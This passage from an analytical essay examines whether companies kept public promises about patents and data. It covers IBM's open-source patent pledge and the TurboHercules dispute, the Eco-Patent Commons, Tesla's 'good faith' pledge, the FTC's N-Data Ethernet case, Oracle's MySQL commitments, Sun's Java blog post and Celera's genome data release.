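Whether the letter broke the pledge depends on the word "assert". IBM had promised not to assert the patents, and Frye restated this as a promise not to sue. Sending a small company a list of patents that its product would infringe is less than suing it but more than staying silent. A customer deciding whether to buy from TurboHercules might not have cared much whether IBM had sued or only sent the list.

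However, the two pledged patents hardly affected TurboHercules's prospects. If IBM had removed them from the list, 104 other granted patents would have remained, none of which it had pledged. IBM also didn't need a patent to stop the business. TurboHercules wanted to sell to companies that ran IBM's operating system, which IBM could decline to license.

The Commission opened an investigation in July 2010 into whether IBM was unfairly tying its mainframe hardware to its operating system. TurboHercules later dropped its complaint for what it called business reasons, according to International Business Times' *Three firms drop EU antitrust complaints against IBM*. Two other small companies also dropped theirs. *IBM offers concession in EU antitrust case* (Steinhauser, 2011) reported that the Commission then closed the investigation. IBM offered to make spare parts and technical information easier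 to obtain to settle a separate inquiry into mainframe maintenance. The TurboHercules dispute ended without a ruling on what the pledge meant.

### More start-ups, but perhaps not because of the list

IBM hoped the pledge would encourage others to build open-source products. Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman (2016), in *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy*, tested whether it did. They followed 2,054 young US software firms from 1999 to 2009 and searched press releases for the first open-source product each firm launched in each of 33 software markets. They found 242 such launches by 85 firms.

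They then matched the pledged patents to the same markets, weighting each patent by its number of claims, the numbered statements that define what it covers. In the quarter of markets with the most pledged claims, start-ups averaged 1.4 launches a year before 2005 and 1.8 from 2005 on. In the quarter with the fewest, the average fell from 0.28 to 0.16.

After allowing for market growth and other differences, Wen and colleagues found that a 10% increase in a market's pledged claims was associated with a 1% to 3% increase in open-source launches. The association was stronger in markets where new software builds heavily on earlier patented work, and there was some evidence of the same pattern where a few companies own most of the patents. A small firm in such a market has the most to fear from a lawsuit. The researchers found no comparable rise in start-ups' closed-source products, which the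 pledge did not protect.

The timing makes it hard to credit the pledge itself with the rise in launches. Launches in the markets that later received many pledged patents were already rising in 2003 and 2004, when IBM was fighting SCO and making its promise about Linux. The researchers saw a similar, somewhat weaker pattern in those years for comparable IBM patents that the company never pledged. Developers may therefore have been responding to IBM's general behaviour rather than to the pledge of specific patents.

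Wen and colleagues accept this, and treat the pledge as a stand-in for everything IBM did to defend open source at the time. They also warn that IBM chose which patents to pledge and may have favoured markets it expected to grow. The study is good evidence that a large company's support can draw in small firms, but weaker evidence that a pledge can do so without the lawsuits and legal funds that accompanied this one.

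### The Eco-Patent Commons

IBM next tried the idea on environmental technology. Large manufacturers own many patents in areas such as waste treatment that have little to do with their main business, and IBM reasoned that they could give these away at little cost. It launched the Eco-Patent Commons in January 2008 with Nokia, Sony and Pitney Bowes, a maker of mailing equipment. Thirteen companies eventually joined. They pledged 248 patents covering 94 inventions. The patents outnumber the inventions because a company needs a separate patent in each country where it wants protection. IBM, Bosch, Xerox and DuPont supplied 77 of the 94 inventions.

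Each member's covenant not to sue over environmentally useful products was irrevocable and remained in force if the member left. Under the defensive termination clause, a member lost its protection from another member's patents only if it asserted an environmental patent against that company, while an outsider lost protection if it asserted any patent against the company.

The commons closed in May 2016. *Green Technology Diffusion* (Contreras, Hall and Helmers, 2018) then examined whether it had helped to spread the inventions. The study used citations from later patents, which roughly show who is building on an invention. Hall and Helmers had tried this before with only about three years of data after most of the pledges, while the new study had citations up to 2017.

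The researchers compared the pledged patents with a control group from the same patent offices, years and technical classes. They left out the four inventions that Hewlett-Packard and Hitachi had pledged last. They compared the gap between the two groups before and after the pledges. If free access had encouraged people to build on the pledged inventions, the gap should have shifted in those inventions' favor.

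By 2017, the 90 pledged inventions had collected about 15 citations each, compared with about 29 for the controls. The pledged patents had been behind from the start. In one statistical model, they received about a quarter fewer citations than the controls, with no change after the pledge. In another, they received about half as many and fell slightly further behind after the pledge, though that decline was only marginally significant. Excluding citations added by patent examiners made little difference to the results.

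The commons produced no measurable increase in later patents, but firms may still have used the inventions. A factory that copies a pledged method for cleaning waste water, and patents nothing of its own, does not appear in citation data. A firm might also see less reason to patent an improvement when the owner of the original has promised not to sue.

Contreras and colleagues therefore also looked for the inventors of later patents that cited a pledged one, and were able to send 71 of them a short questionnaire. Ten answered. Five had known that their patent cited the pledged one, but none had known that the pledged patent was in the commons. The sample is tiny, but all ten worked for Bosch, IBM, DuPont or Xerox, the four largest contributors. If these companies' own inventors had not heard that the patents were free to use, inventors elsewhere were unlikely to have heard either.

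### Why nobody came for the patents

Interviews with people from seven member companies, and from the two organisations that hosted the commons, help explain the result. Most companies joined at the urging of their environmental or social responsibility departments, and no interviewee gave publicity as the main reason. Membership was free, and several interviewees thought their employers would have refused to pay a fee. A typical member did almost nothing more after choosing its patents. At least three interviewees did not know that the commons had closed more than a year earlier.

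The group did not ask users to register, because it feared this would put them off. As a result, no member could tell whether anyone was using its patents, and managers had no success stories to justify more effort. The website listed patents by company instead of by technology, and some of the patent numbers were wrong. A visitor who found something useful got the patent document but no help making the invention work.

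The commons also offered little to the developing countries its founders hoped to help. A patent has force only in the country that granted it, and the members had no pledged patents in any low-income country. They had 12 in the middle-income countries of Latin America: seven in Brazil, four in Mexico and one in Argentina. A workshop in Kenya could already have used all the inventions for free. It lacked equipment and engineers, which the members had not offered.

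### What happens when a pledged patent lapses

By July 2017, 82% of the pledged patents were no longer in force. About 38% had lapsed because their owners stopped paying renewal fees, 26% had reached the end of their term, and 18% were applications that a patent office had rejected or the company had withdrawn.

Letting a pledged patent lapse gives users more freedom than the pledge did, though it may look like the company is abandoning its promise. The owner has to publish how the invention works in return for a patent, and that description remains public after the patent lapses. In a country where the patent has lapsed, the owner can no longer exclude others, so anyone may use the invention, including people whose products do nothing for the environment and people who have sued the former owner. The only remaining risk is that another live patent covers part of the same product.

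The members had not promised to keep paying the fees that kept their patents in force. In the United States, a large company owed $1,600 three and a half years after a patent's grant and $7,400 at eleven and a half years, so it saved money by dropping a patent it had promised not to enforce. But the lapses also limit the value of the pledges, because pledging a patent that the company would soon have dropped anyway gave the public only a few years of early access.

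Xerox is the clearest example. It pledged its patents on several versions of a method for drawing contaminants out of soil. Four of the patents had already expired by the time of the pledge, and the last expired less than 18 months later. Other members paid to keep their pledged patents. Fuji Xerox still held a waste-water patent in four of the five places where it had applied for one, and IBM maintained a patent from 2001 on a manufacturing process that used mercury.

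### Tesla and "good faith"

In June 2014 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised on the company's blog that Tesla would not "initiate patent lawsuits" against people who used its technology "in good faith". Contreras (2014) wrote that week, in *Tesla Motors and the Rise of Non-ICT Patent Pledges*, that some people praised the promise as a service to the environment, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Musk gave a commercial reason for it. He wrote that Tesla's real competition was the "enormous flood of gasoline cars" leaving the world's factories, not the "small trickle" of other companies' electric cars.

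Tesla's promise was much wider than IBM's, because it applied to all of Tesla's patents. It was also much less exact, and an engineer reading it could not be sure of qualifying. Southern California Edison, an electricity company in the same survey by Contreras, had by contrast offered everyone a free licence under any patent that resulted from one numbered application on smart meters. An engineer could look up that application and know what the company was offering.

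IBM withdrew protection from anyone who filed a certain kind of lawsuit, which is a public event. Tesla required good faith, which is a judgment about someone's conduct or state of mind, and its announcement gave no test for it. A lenient reading might exclude only a company that sued Tesla. A stricter one might also exclude a company that copied the look of Tesla's cars or enforced its own patents against other makers of electric vehicles. Tesla also promised only not to "initiate" lawsuits, which leaves it free to countersue.

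Suppose Ana Ruiz, the workshop owner, had spent her $200,000 on a production line for battery packs because of Musk's post. She would naturally argue estoppel again, but this time she would also have to show that she had acted in good faith. Tesla could reply that nobody should risk so much money on a condition the announcement did not explain.

The announcement nevertheless had imitators. Toyota opened patents on hydrogen fuel-cell vehicles in January 2015. A 2017 documentary shows Al Gore, the former US vice president, proposing a trade during the 2015 Paris climate negotiations. India would give up its plans for coal power, and SolarCity, a solar company that Musk chaired, would let developing countries use its patents for free. It is unclear whether SolarCity ever made the pledge.

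### Did the companies give up anything valuable?

The 500 patents IBM pledged seem to have been about as valuable as comparable ones, despite the common suspicion that companies pledge only patents they would not miss. Wen and colleagues paired each pledged patent, including a few from other companies, with a randomly chosen patent of about the same age in the same narrow technical class. By the end of 2004, later patents had cited the pledged ones 11.4 times on average and the others 12.3 times, a difference that could easily be chance. IBM's pledged patents also did about as well as similar ones that it kept. They had slightly fewer claims, about 17 against 19, so they may have been a little narrower or easier to challenge in court.

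IBM also drew the pledged patents from across its software portfolio, not just from an area it had neglected. They were spread over software markets in much the same way as its other patents, with the most in operating systems, file management and databases.

Even a good patent can cost a company little to pledge. IBM gave up income it was unlikely to collect, because it was already profiting from the spread of Linux and would have angered its allies by suing open-source developers. The pledge also applied only to open-source software, so IBM could still charge the makers of closed programs for the same 500 patents.

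The suspicion fits the Eco-Patent Commons better. The organisers advertised that members need not part with anything essential to their business, and the members chose accordingly. Nokia pledged a way of turning old mobile phones into calculators, and Pitney Bowes pledged a design for scales that are harder to damage by overloading. Compared with the control group, the pledged patents had fewer claims and protected their inventions in fewer countries, both common signs of lower value. However, Hall and Helmers found in earlier work that these patents were about as valuable as the rest of their owners' portfolios. Members were therefore giving up more than just their worst patents, but the inventions came from fields in which they did not compete.

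Tesla had pledged all its patents, so it could not hold back the best ones. How much it gave up depended on whom it would accept as acting in good faith. It gave up a great deal if that included any rival that built a competing car without suing Tesla, but very little if Tesla could exclude a rival whenever the competition became uncomfortable.

IBM kept its 2005 pledge through the TurboHercules dispute, though it came close to narrowing the pledge when it referred to "qualified" companies. The pledged patents all dated from 1993, 1997 or 2001 and have since expired, as a US patent generally lasts 20 years from the application. The members of the Eco-Patent Commons also kept their pledge, in that their covenants remained in force after the organisation closed. Tesla's announcement is too vague to support any of the four outcomes by itself, because its wording would let Tesla sue a competitor,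 accuse it of bad faith and still claim to have kept its promise.

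## When the technology is sold: Ethernet patents, MySQL and Java

Moderna, IBM and Tesla had to decide what to do about their own pledges, but when a company sells its technology, that decision passes to a buyer that made no pledge. Existing licences still bind the buyer of a US patent, but a pledge may not count as a licence, and Contreras found it unclear whether common law or antitrust law requires a later owner to honour a pledge. The buyer may also have less reason to do so, because the seller may have profited from the technology's spread, while a firm that has bought only the patents has to charge for them.

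### A $1,000 licence for Ethernet

Ethernet is the dominant standard for connecting computers by cable within a building. It comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), where employees of equipment makers sit on the working groups that write the standards. In 1994 one such group was preparing Fast Ethernet, which would be ten times as fast as the existing version, and wanted new equipment to work with the millions of connections already in use. National Semiconductor, a chipmaker, proposed its NWay technology, which detects the speed that the equipment at the other end of a cable can handle.

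The group could have chosen one of the competing techniques that several members had developed, or left the feature out. National disclosed that it had applied for a patent, and in a letter of 7 June 1994 it promised that if the IEEE chose NWay, anyone could license it for a single payment of $1,000. The IEEE adopted NWay because of this promise, according to the *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2008), which sets out the US Federal Trade Commission's case. National also benefited, because the promise removed worries about cost and so sped up sales of its own Fast Ethernet products.

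In 1998 National transferred the resulting patents to Vertical Networks, a start-up founded by its former employees. It gave Vertical a copy of the letter, and the two companies acknowledged in their contract that some of the patents might be subject to IEEE commitments. In 2001 Vertical was looking for new revenue, and in March 2002 it wrote to the IEEE that new terms would "supersede" National's, offering licences at "reasonable" royalties instead of $1,000. It then listed target companies that together made most of the world's Ethernet connections, and sued several of them.

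In late 2003 Vertical passed the patents to Negotiated Data Solutions, or N-Data, whose only business was collecting patent royalties. Its owner, Alan Loudermilk, had been Vertical's patent lawyer and had acknowledged in writing that the patents might be encumbered. N-Data refused requests for the $1,000 licence. By then manufacturers could not drop NWay without making their products incompatible with other equipment.

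### An unfair practice, by three votes to two

In January 2008 the FTC announced a settlement with N-Data. The agency argued that N-Data had engaged in both unfair methods of competition and unfair acts or practices, which Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits. It did not allege that National had deceived anyone in 1994, or that N-Data had violated the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute.

The competition theory was that N-Data had coerced manufacturers who were locked into the standard, and that its demands threatened to raise prices across the industry and discourage companies from relying on standards. For the second theory, the FTC had to show that consumers had suffered a substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. The precedent was its case against Orkin, a pest-control company that had sold customers lifetime treatment for a fixed annual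 fee and later raised the fee.

Neither theory required a manufacturer to prove that it had read National's letter. The FTC found it enough that the industry had relied on the promise "at least indirectly", which is close to the presumption of reliance that Contreras later proposed. But the FTC also stressed that breaking a commitment is not in itself an unfair practice. If Halden, the pump maker, had sold its patents to a firm that then sued Ana Ruiz, this reasoning would hardly have helped her, because no standards body had chosen Halden's pump over a rival design and the industry was not locked in to it.

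The settlement restored the $1,000 price by requiring N-Data to offer each company the licence on National's terms before enforcing the patents. If the company did not accept within 120 days, N-Data could sue, but had to make a second offer at $35,000. Only a company that also let that offer lapse could face a larger claim. N-Data could transfer the patents only to a single buyer that agreed to be bound, and the order itself (FTC, 2008) covered N-Data's "successors and assigns". The order was to last 20 years, longer than the patents had left.

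Three commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, Jon Leibowitz and Thomas Rosch, voted for the settlement. The chairman, Deborah Majoras, disputed both the law and the facts. In *Dissenting Statement of Chairman Majoras*, Majoras (2008) wrote that NWay was an optional part of the standard and that no company had tried to accept the $1,000 offer until after Vertical changed the terms. Only three companies had bought licences from Vertical, and only one had paid materially more than $1,000. N-Data had collected nothing from those agreements. Most users had apparently preferred to infringe and risk paying small damages.

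Majoras also blamed the IEEE. Other patent owners had changed their letters before 2002, and when Vertical sent its new terms, the IEEE's patent administrator asked for edits but did not object to dropping the $1,000 price. The IEEE then posted Vertical's letter on its website beside National's. This is the best argument in the dissent, because it suggests people in the industry did not regard such letters as permanent. But National had made its offer to "any requesting party", and it is not obvious that the IEEE could give it up on behalf of every manufacturer.

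Majoras also objected to treating large computer makers as "consumers". She pointed out that any of them could have signed a binding agreement with National while the offer stood. Richards later made a similar argument about Moderna, treating its promise as an invitation to ask for a contract. But National's offer had no closing date, so manufacturers had little reason to hurry. In its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2008), the FTC majority rejected Majoras's version of the facts and denied that all the affected companies were large and sophisticated.

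The other dissenter worried about the theory's effect in state courts. The majority had avoided the Sherman Act partly so that private plaintiffs could not use the case to claim triple damages in federal court. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic* (2008), Kovacic replied that many state courts interpret their own unfair-competition laws in light of FTC decisions, and that some states allow private suits for triple damages. Such suits would help a manufacturer facing a broken pledge. Kovacic also warned that an agency may relax its standards when the other side has said it will not fight, as N-Data had.

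A group of state attorneys general supported the settlement, and in September 2008 the commission made it final by three votes to one (FTC, 2008). N-Data admitted no violation. Because it settled, no court decided whether breaking a previous owner's promise is an unfair practice.

Users can also protect themselves during a sale, if they hear about it. In 2011 the bankrupt telecommunications company Nortel planned to sell about 4,000 patents "free and clear" of other parties' interests. Contreras recounts that the IEEE and several manufacturers objected that this might cancel promises Nortel had made to standards bodies, and that the buyers, a consortium that included several large manufacturers, agreed to honour them. A growing number of standards bodies now require any buyer to take on the seller's promises, but most did not when Contreras surveyed them in 2015.

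### Oracle's ten commitments on MySQL

In April 2009 Oracle, the largest seller of closed-source database software, agreed to buy Sun Microsystems for about $7.4 billion. Sun owned MySQL, a popular open-source database that it published under the GPL, a copyleft licence. It also sold commercial licences to companies that did not want to follow the GPL's terms. Since Oracle would own the copyright, it could stop releasing new versions under the GPL or let the free version fall behind.

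The European Commission opened an in-depth investigation in September. On 14 December, Oracle (2009) published ten commitments "to further reassure the Commission", which would apply worldwide for five years after the purchase. The most important was to keep releasing new versions of MySQL under the GPL. Whenever Oracle improved the paid Enterprise Edition, it would release an improved free Community Edition at the same time. It also promised to spend more on MySQL research and development in each of the next three years than the $24 million Sun had spent in its last financial year.

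Three commitments protected companies that make storage engines, the components that write a database's data to disk. Oracle promised to maintain the interface that connects these engines to MySQL. It also promised not to claim that using the interface required a company to publish its engine under the GPL, and to extend the companies' existing commercial licences until as late as December 2014. The remaining promises covered customer support, a free manual and two advisory boards.

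Critics were unimpressed by the list. openlife.cc's *We scared Oracle a little* pointed out that several items, including the customer advisory board and the manual, only continued what MySQL already did. Michael Widenius, a MySQL co-founder known as Monty, argued in *Oracle gives only empty promises* (Monty, 2009) that if Oracle were sincere, it would have attached a perpetual and irrevocable exception to the code of each release, so that storage-engine companies would not have to negotiate new terms when the five years ended. Such an exception would have been stronger than a promise not to assert rights, but it could not have forced Oracle to release another version.

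The announcement also contained a paragraph on forward-looking statements like the one that later hurt Pfizer and BioNTech. Oracle identified "shall", "commits" and "will" as words that signalled such statements, and warned readers against "undue reliance" on them. It had used the same verbs to make its promises. But the risks it listed mostly concerned whether the purchase would go through, so a court might have read the warning more narrowly than Richards read Moderna's.

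The European Commission approved the purchase on 21 January 2010. Oracle had written to eight companies, four of which made storage engines, pledging to put the first three commitments into their contracts. In *Case No COMP/M.5529* (2010), the Commission considered those letters binding. It described the other seven commitments as "merely unilateral declarations not legally binding on Oracle", but took them into account anyway.

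The Commission gave two reasons for believing Oracle. The owner of an open-source project depends on the trust of outside developers, who might move to a fork or another database if Oracle neglected MySQL. Neglect would also damage Oracle's reputation with customers of its other software. The Commission thought five years was long enough for those alternatives to grow. Oracle's handling of InnoDB, the most widely used storage engine for MySQL, was some evidence against relying on its good will. Oracle had bought InnoDB in 2005 and kept it under the GPL, but the Commission found internal documents showing that Oracle had planned to shift its development work to closed versions. Widenius challenged the approval in court, and the pledges were the main issue, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A few thoughts on Oracle's Sun takeover and Widenius appeal*.

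### MySQL after the five years

Oracle scheduled meetings of the customer advisory board for May and June 2010. In September 2014, a few months before the commitments ran out, it published a development version of MySQL 5.7 and put the source code on GitHub, the code-sharing site. That month it also announced new extensions for only the paid Enterprise Edition, according to MySQL's *News and Events*. The commitment allowed this, because it required each new free version to be better than the last but not to equal the paid one. The spending promise is harder to assess, because Oracle gave outsiders no right to check its accounts.

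The open version outlived the commitments by more than a decade. In 2026 Oracle released MySQL 9.7, with new features in both editions. But development had slowed. Commits, the recorded changes to the code, fell from 22,360 in 2010 to 4,730 in 2024, according to figures from the database-services firm Percona, reported by longform.social. Commits are a rough measure, since mature software may need fewer changes and developers can bundle many changes into one. Percona was also campaigning for a change in how MySQL was run. However, layoffs also suggest a decline. Heise's *No end for MySQL* reported that Oracle laid off about 70 of MySQL's core developers in September 2025, after moving resources to HeatWave, its proprietary cloud database.

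In early 2026 more than 500 people signed an open letter asking Oracle to discuss an independent foundation for MySQL. A meeting on 5 March produced no agreement, according to LinuxInsider. Oracle instead promised more features for the Community Edition, a public roadmap and better explanations when it rejected outsiders' code. Some of the campaigners started their own body, the OurSQL Foundation, that spring, but Oracle still owned the MySQL name and copyright. By September, Oracle had announced a steering committee of outside experts to give "strategic guidance" (Oracle, *MySQL Newsletter*, 2026).

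The Commission was therefore right that Oracle would not close MySQL, even after Oracle's promises expired. Its reasoning was weaker on investment, because a licence cannot force an owner to employ programmers and Oracle's spending promise had covered only three years.

### Sun's congratulations and Google's defence

Sun also owned Java, a programming language with a library of ready-made code for common tasks. Programmers use that code through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are organised into packages. After licence talks with Sun failed, Google used the structure of 37 of these packages in Android, its mobile operating system, so that Java programmers could easily write apps for it.

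When Google announced Android in November 2007, Sun's chief executive, Jonathan Schwartz, offered "heartfelt congratulations" on the company's blog. But he later testified that Sun disliked what Google was doing and that "we weren't going to stop it by complaining about it", according to ITPro's *Former Sun chief backs Google in feud with Oracle*. Oracle took over Sun in 2010 and sued Google that August for infringing its Java patents and copyrights. Oracle later deleted the blog post, according to TechRadar's *Oracle quietly deletes blog praising Android*.

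Google's defences included equitable estoppel, based on Sun's conduct. Piana's *Verdict in Oracle v. Google* reproduces the two questions the judge put to the jury in 2012. The jury found that Sun or Oracle had behaved in a way that it knew, or should have known, would reasonably lead Google to believe it needed no licence. But it answered no when asked whether Google had in fact reasonably relied on that behaviour in deciding to use the structure of the packages without a licence.

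The timing probably hurt Google, because Schwartz's post congratulated it on a system it had already built. Moderna's promise similarly came after Pfizer and BioNTech had started on their vaccine. The failed negotiations were also awkward for Google because they suggested it knew it might need permission. At a later trial, Oracle's most prominent argument was that Google had known this and chosen to "make enemies" instead, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Rule 50 Motion* (2016).

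Judge William Alsup never ruled on estoppel. Google no longer needed the defence, because the jury had cleared it of patent infringement and Alsup had held that copyright did not protect the structure of the Java packages. In *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law on Equitable Defenses* (2012), he left estoppel open in case an appeal revived the claim, but rejected two related defences. He held that Google had no implied licence, because Sun's praise did not amount to permission and it would be "most bizarre" to infer a licence after talks for an actual one had failed. He also held that Sun had not waived its rights by privately deciding not to sue, because it could change its mind unless it had induced Google to rely on that decision.

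The appeal did revive the copyright claim, and estoppel with it. Before the second trial, the technology-policy site Project DISCO expected Google to argue that Sun had known about Android, praised it in public and repeatedly said that copyright did not protect the parts of APIs that programs need in order to work together. Oracle could answer that Sun had not known at first what Google was copying. But in 2016 the jury found that Google's copying was fair use, a copyright exception that does not depend on what the owner has said. If the jury had found for Oracle, Alsup would have considered estoppel without the jury in a later phase, but the verdict made that unnecessary. After further appeals, the US Supreme Court ended the case in Google's favour in 2021, also on fair use.

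### Who could enforce, and at what cost

N-Data, a separate company that had made no promise to anyone, acquired the Ethernet patents alone, while Oracle bought all of Sun and kept it as a subsidiary. This made it easier in the Java case to decide whether the new owner was bound by the earlier promise. The verdict form referred to the conduct of "Sun and/or Oracle" without separating them, so if Google had proved reliance, Oracle could hardly have avoided responsibility by arguing that a previous management had written the blog post.

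| | Who could enforce the promise | For how long | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet | The FTC, which chose to act | 20 years under the order, longer than the life of the patents | $1,000 for a manufacturer that took the first offer, after nearly six years of higher demands |
| MySQL | Eight companies, for three of the ten commitments | Five years after the purchase | No lawsuit by users, but no clear right to bring one for the other seven commitments |
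| Java | Nobody, since Google failed to persuade the jury that it had relied on Sun's conduct | No fixed period | Eleven years of litigation |

Google could afford to defend itself for that long. It submitted a bill for about $4 million in costs after the first trial alone, according to Groklaw (2012), and faced an $8.8 billion claim at the second. A small developer who had built a product relying on Schwartz's post would probably have settled or stopped selling it. The FTC's order cost users far less, but they could not obtain one themselves, and the FTC would not have issued it if one commissioner had voted differently.

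Vertical and N-Data withdrew National's pledge, and the FTC restored most of it. Oracle kept its central MySQL commitment for the full five years and beyond, though nobody outside the company can confirm that it spent what it promised. Schwartz congratulated Google on Android without promising it anything, so Sun had no pledge to keep or break.

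## Celera and the promise to publish the human genome

Celera Genomics promised to publish data that did not yet exist, whereas Oracle had promised to keep publishing a program that users already had. In 1998, before the company had a name, its founders said it would sequence the human genome, the complete set of human DNA, within three years and release the results for free every three months. Because nobody outside the company would see the data until then, Celera could break the promise by delaying a release.

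### What a DNA sequence was worth

DNA is a long chain made from four kinds of chemical unit, usually written as the letters A, C, G and T. The human genome contains about 3 billion units, and sequencing means finding their order. Genes make up only about 3% of the genome, but a drug company that knows a gene's sequence can look for medicines that act on the gene's protein, or develop a test for a disease the gene causes.

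In 1998, companies were sequencing genes only as they needed them. David Galas, who ran research at a small biotechnology firm, told a congressional hearing that June that even a rough version of the genome would have saved his firm about $1.5 million in the previous year. The hearing record, *The Human Genome Project* (House Committee on Science, 1998), also shows how much money was at stake in keeping data secret. Until 1997, the biologist Craig Venter, who was to lead Celera, ran a non-profit institute under an agreement with Human Genome Sciences, a company that sold genetic data to drug makers. The institute gave up $38 million in payments to end the agreement because Venter wanted to publish its data.

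Perkin-Elmer, which would own 80% of the new company, had its own reason to favour openness. It made the sequencing machines, which cost about $300,000 each, and expected to sell more of them if many laboratories could use the data. The raw sequence would be free, but Perkin-Elmer also planned to earn money from software for searching the genome, tests for genetic differences between people, and patents on 100 to 300 medically important genes.

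### The promise to Congress

Venter told the hearing that the company planned to put its data "into the public domain at least every 3 months" and to release the complete genome at the end of the project. He added in written answers that researchers would pay nothing for the sequence and that the company would place no restrictions on it. Venter and colleagues wrote in *Science* that month that complete public availability was an essential feature of the business plan.

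Members of Congress asked how they could be sure that Celera would publish the genome. Venter pointed to the $38 million, which was good evidence of his own views but did not bind Perkin-Elmer. His oath required him to describe the plan honestly but did not commit him to carrying it out.

Two other witnesses pointed out that the company could abandon its promises. Maynard Olson, a geneticist at the University of Washington, wrote that they "cannot be regarded as binding commitments" and that Perkin-Elmer was free, "as it should be", to change its position. Francis Collins, who directed the genome programme at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), did not doubt Venter's sincerity, but warned that the company's needs or managers could change, or its shareholders could decide to stop giving the data away. He thought the best safeguard was to keep the public project going.

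### The 24-hour rule

That project, the Human Genome Project, began in 1990. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, its leaders agreed that laboratories should release assembled stretches of human sequence of at least 1,000 letters daily. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to biologists studying a tiny worm, who had long shared unfinished data to catch errors and avoid duplicating work. Daily release also made it harder to patent genes whose function nobody yet understood.

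Venter and a colleague objected in *Science* that laboratories should not have to release data they had not checked, and Olson, who supported open access, boycotted the meeting. In 1997 some centres also fell short of the rule by releasing data only every quarter, the same interval that Venter would offer a year later.

But the public project could enforce its release rule. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing and required rapid release in their grants. In 1997 Germany's research ministry planned to give German companies an early look at its laboratories' data. US officials warned that this would exclude the German programme from the project, and by the following year the ministry had dropped the plan for its sequencing laboratories. Nobody could threaten Celera's funding in the same way. When critics complained that quarterly release broke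 the Bermuda rule, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

### How the promise shrank

By April 2000 Celera had begun selling its human data, and its promise had changed. Venter (2000), in *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter, Ph.D*, told the same House subcommittee that Celera would release the genome free on its own website "when it is completed". He did not mention releasing data every three months. Until then the human data was available to subscribers, including Pfizer, Novartis and Amgen. Venter compared this to a newspaper, which nobody calls secretive for charging its readers. His 1998 promise to give the data away makes that comparison less fair.

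Celera also benefited from the public project's openness. In January 2000 Celera's own sequence covered 81% of the genome, and adding the public project's data raised coverage to 90%. The public project could not use Celera's data in return.

Subscribers were paying mainly for early access, since they knew the public project would eventually publish the same genes. If Celera had released its data every three months, it would have had much less to sell. Investors also seem to have viewed openness as a threat. On 14 March 2000, President Bill Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair issued a statement supporting free access to genome data, and Celera's shares fell 19% that day, according to The Scientist's *Clinton, Blair Stoke Debate on Gene Data*. The statement did not oblige any company to release anything, according to a White House briefing carried by International Information Programs.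 In June, the day after Celera announced its first assembly of the genome, the drug company Immunex signed a five-year subscription that an analyst quoted by Pihl-Carey valued at $25 million to $50 million.

### The 2001 paper

Celera published its draft genome in *Science* in February 2001, a day after the public project published its own in *Nature*. *Science* normally required authors to deposit DNA sequences in GenBank, a free public database, but it let Celera keep the data on the company's website. The journal held a copy in escrow, according to BBC News' *Genome data access row* (2000).

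Academic scientists could download up to a million letters of the genome a week without signing a formal agreement. At that rate, copying the whole genome would have taken almost 58 years. They could download more if they agreed not to pass the data on or use it commercially. Unless their employer paid for access, scientists at companies had to sign an agreement not to commercialise their results (Smaglik, 2000). Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year, and universities that subscribed paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory.

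Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, called the arrangement "an excellent solution for scientists". John Sulston, who had led Britain's part of the public project, thought it would harm medical research, according to Progress Educational Trust. A year later, Kennedy described the arrangement to Russo as "an aberration" but would not rule out another (*Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*).

The terms fell short even of what Venter had promised ten months earlier, when he said Celera would not restrict how scientists used the data and would seek protection only against rival database operators that tried to resell it.

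### Into the public database

Celera's restrictions lost their value as the public project sequenced the same genes, work it finished in 2003. The Scientist reported that a version of Celera's genome entered GenBank in February 2004, alongside a new scientific paper. In spring 2005 the company announced that it would close its subscription service and put all its human, mouse and rat data, about 30 billion letters, into the public domain from 1 July. Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data* noted that much of the data duplicated what was already public, though it would help scientists check for errors.

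By then Celera had earned hundreds of millions of dollars from selling access, according to The Scientist's *Dueling Databases*, but its subscriptions were expiring. GRAIN's *Celera to quit selling genome information* reported that Celera expected revenue of only $29 million to $32 million that year. Celera's sister company, Applied Biosystems, made laboratory equipment and tests for genetic variants, and hoped that free data would lead scientists to order more tests. Perkin-Elmer had reasoned similarly in 1998, and openness suited the group again once it could no longer charge much for the data.

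### What a two-year restriction cost

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams identified 1,682 genes that Celera sequenced before the public project did, about 6% of all known human genes, and measured what happened to them. Celera's terms covered each gene from 2001 until the public project sequenced it too, in 2002 or 2003.

Williams used a standard catalogue of links between genes and traits to count the scientific papers from 2001 to 2009 that linked each gene to a disease or other trait. The catalogue also recorded whether scientists had found any link for each gene, and how certain it was. To measure product development, Williams checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on the gene by 2009.

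Celera's genes averaged 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a test, compared with 5.4% of the others. These gaps exaggerate the effect of the restrictions, because part of the public project had first targeted genes that scientists already thought medically important, leaving Celera with less promising ones. After allowing for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, Williams estimated that the restrictions reduced research and product development by about 20% to 30%.

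In a further test that followed the same genes over time, the number of papers on a gene rose in the first year after the gene became public and stayed higher. This suggests that scientists had not merely been holding back finished work until the restrictions ended.

The most convincing test compared Celera's genes only with one another. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications did not predict which genes would be released later. The number of new papers per year soon became similar in the two groups. But scientists remained less likely to have found a link to a trait for the genes released in 2003, and the gap was still statistically significant in 2008. The results are consistent with each extra year of restriction permanently setting research back by a year.

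The effect is surprisingly large, given that everyone knew the restrictions would soon end and academics could use the data for free. Williams attributes it to the difficulty of making deals. A company that developed a test from one of Celera's genes needed a licence to sell it, and usually had to negotiate after spending the money to develop it, when its bargaining position was weak. Some companies apparently chose not to develop tests for this reason.

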